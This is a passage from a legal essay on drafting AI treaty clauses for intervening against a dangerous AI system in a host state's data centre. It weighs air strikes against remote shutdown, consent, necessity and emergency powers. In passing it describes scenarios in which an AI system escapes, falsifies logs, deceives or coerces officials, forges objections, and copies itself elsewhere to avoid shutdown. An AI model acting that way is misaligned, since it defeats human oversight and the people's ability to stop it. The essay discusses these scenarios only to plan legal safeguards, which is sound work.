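| | Air strike | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |
| It holds unless revoked | Remote shutdown | Lawful | Lawful | Probably lawful |
| | Air strike | Lawful | Lawful | Unlawful once the host objects |
| It never suffices without fresh consent | Remote shutdown | Lawful | Probably lawful | Probably lawful |
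| | Air strike | Lawful, because of the fresh consent | Unlawful | Unlawful |

The table assumes that the remote shutdown does not amount to force. If it does, the answers for the air strike apply to it too.

If the host agrees, the three views give the same result. But the host can consent only for its own territory. Buchan notes that cyber operations that use AI can easily spread to computers in other countries. If an operation against this data centre damaged a neighbour's network, the host's consent would not excuse the damage.

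Silence is likely to matter much more in AI cases than it has in military ones. After a coup, the people in power usually have days to object, as Niger's junta did. A host government might not know that the AI system has escaped, since the firm running it has seen only false logs. Raube would allow the strike in that situation, while de Wet and Corten would not. States have hardly tested this disagreement in practice, but most cases under an AI treaty could depend on it. De Wet's requirement need not cause much delay if the host has an official on call who can give consent at any hour.

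Raube would forbid the air strike if the host objected beforehand, but foreign aircraft could destroy the building before the host's cabinet had met. Her exception for governments that attack their own civilians, or cannot protect them, would not help the intervening states much, because most of the victims here are outside the host state.

The host may have good reasons to object. The same building might house its hospitals' computers, its engineers might be about to isolate the system, or they might want the hardware intact to find out what happened. Under Buchan and Tsagourias's approach, the strike could go ahead anyway, as long as it stayed within the clause. That is hard to defend when a less destructive option is available.

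### Drafting a better clause

A treaty should list each permitted measure, to avoid a dispute like the one over "action" in the Treaty of Guarantee. An AI treaty could permit inspection and remote shutdown over the host's objection, but require the host's fresh consent or Security Council authorization for an air strike. The other parties could not threaten to bomb an unwilling host on the treaty's authority alone, but the measures it did permit would be much easier to defend in law.

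If negotiators insist on including a right to use force, they should put it in a separate treaty. A conflict with a peremptory norm can void a whole treaty, so a disputed right to bomb data centres could put the rules on inspection and chip monitoring at risk if they were in the same treaty. ECOWAS kept its intervention clause in a separate Protocol, though not necessarily for this reason.

The treaty should also specify who decides whether an emergency exists, and preferably separate that decision from the decision to intervene. In Cyprus, Turkey made both. In the Burundi crisis, the African Union's Peace and Security Council threatened to use a power that belonged to the Assembly. An expert panel could confirm the facts about an AI system, and a council could then choose the response, with neither the host nor the state that reported the emergency voting. The panel would need access to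 the data centre's records, because a system that can falsify logs could also mislead outsiders.

Niger shows why the treaty must specify who may object. The treaty could name two officials in each country and require them to confirm any objection through separate channels. It would also need a rule for the period after a coup, since the ECOWAS Protocol has none. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, would be a harder case. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could accept inspections without becoming a party, as it does for nuclear facilities. But Article XII does not specify whether Taiwan could object to a Protective Action there, and Beijing might claim to speak for it.

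AI adds a problem that none of the earlier cases had. Colgan and colleagues warn that a capable system could persuade, deceive or coerce the people who would otherwise order a shutdown. It could presumably forge a government's objection or trick a minister into making one. Such an objection would not express the state's will. But an intervening state could use that possibility as an excuse to ignore a genuine refusal, so the parties should agree beforehand on how to verify an objection.

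The treaty should not rely on a notice period to keep an unwilling state in compliance. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires 90 days' notice of withdrawal, and the draft AI treaty requires a year. The notice period may keep the host legally bound, but it cannot stop the host from immediately expelling inspectors or disconnecting a switch. Scher and colleagues would require a departing state to give up or disable its chips during the year, but this also depends on the state's cooperation. Locks that need regular foreign approval avoid this weakness if the host cannot remove them.

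The draft also provides that a state remains subject to Protective Actions after it withdraws. Under the Vienna Convention, withdrawal normally ends a state's obligations, but a treaty can provide otherwise. Someone who thinks treaty consent is binding might therefore argue that the state's consent continues. That would be the most objectionable form of advance consent, because the state could never take it back. The state's position would resemble Cuba's under the treaty of 1903.

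### When there are only minutes

International bodies have never acted within minutes. The African Union gave Burundi four days to accept its force. The draft AI treaty gives a state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint, five days to explain itself, and 24 hours from the Executive Council's decision to admit inspectors. An emergency lasting minutes would be over before any of these deadlines expired.

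The host may be unable to act quickly even if it wants to. Colgan and colleagues find that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully cut power to an escaped AI system fast enough. Cutting the power might not work anyway, because data centres that lost their grid connection in two recent incidents kept running on backup power. A treaty should therefore first require each party to give a domestic official the legal power and the technical means to stop a dangerous system. If the host can stop the system itself, the question of whether its advance consent to foreign action still holds does not arise.

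The parties could give one person the power to order a temporary remote shutdown if the host does not act. The draft already gives the Director-General, who heads its technical body, a similar power over the rules. The Director-General can tighten the training limits immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. An emergency shutdown could expire much sooner, perhaps after two or three days, unless the council extended it. The host could argue its case while the system was off.

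Where no clause clearly applies, a state might plead necessity. Under the International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility, necessity can excuse an otherwise unlawful act if the act is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. The act must not seriously damage another state's essential interests, and the state pleading necessity must not have contributed to the danger. The plea could plausibly cover an unauthorized remote shutdown that stopped attacks on hospitals.

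Necessity is a much weaker justification for bombing a data centre, because it cannot excuse the breach of a peremptory norm. In the Commission's best-known example of necessity, Britain bombed the *Torrey Canyon*, a wrecked Liberian tanker, in 1967 to burn off the oil polluting the British coast, and no state protested. But the ship lay outside any state's territory, and its owner had abandoned it.

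A state that acts on a disputed legal basis may have to pay for the damage. The Commission's Articles leave open whether it owes compensation even when necessity excuses the act. A treaty could settle this in advance by promising the host prompt payment if the panel proves wrong. That might make a government more willing to accept a shutdown when it doubts the evidence but has no time to check it.

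Even a lawful and well-timed shutdown could fail if copies of the system are running elsewhere. Colgan and colleagues concede that a shutdown is unlikely to work if a system can move to new hardware faster than people can find it and issue an order. The other parties might then have to shut down data centres in several countries at once, and one host state's consent would not cover the others.
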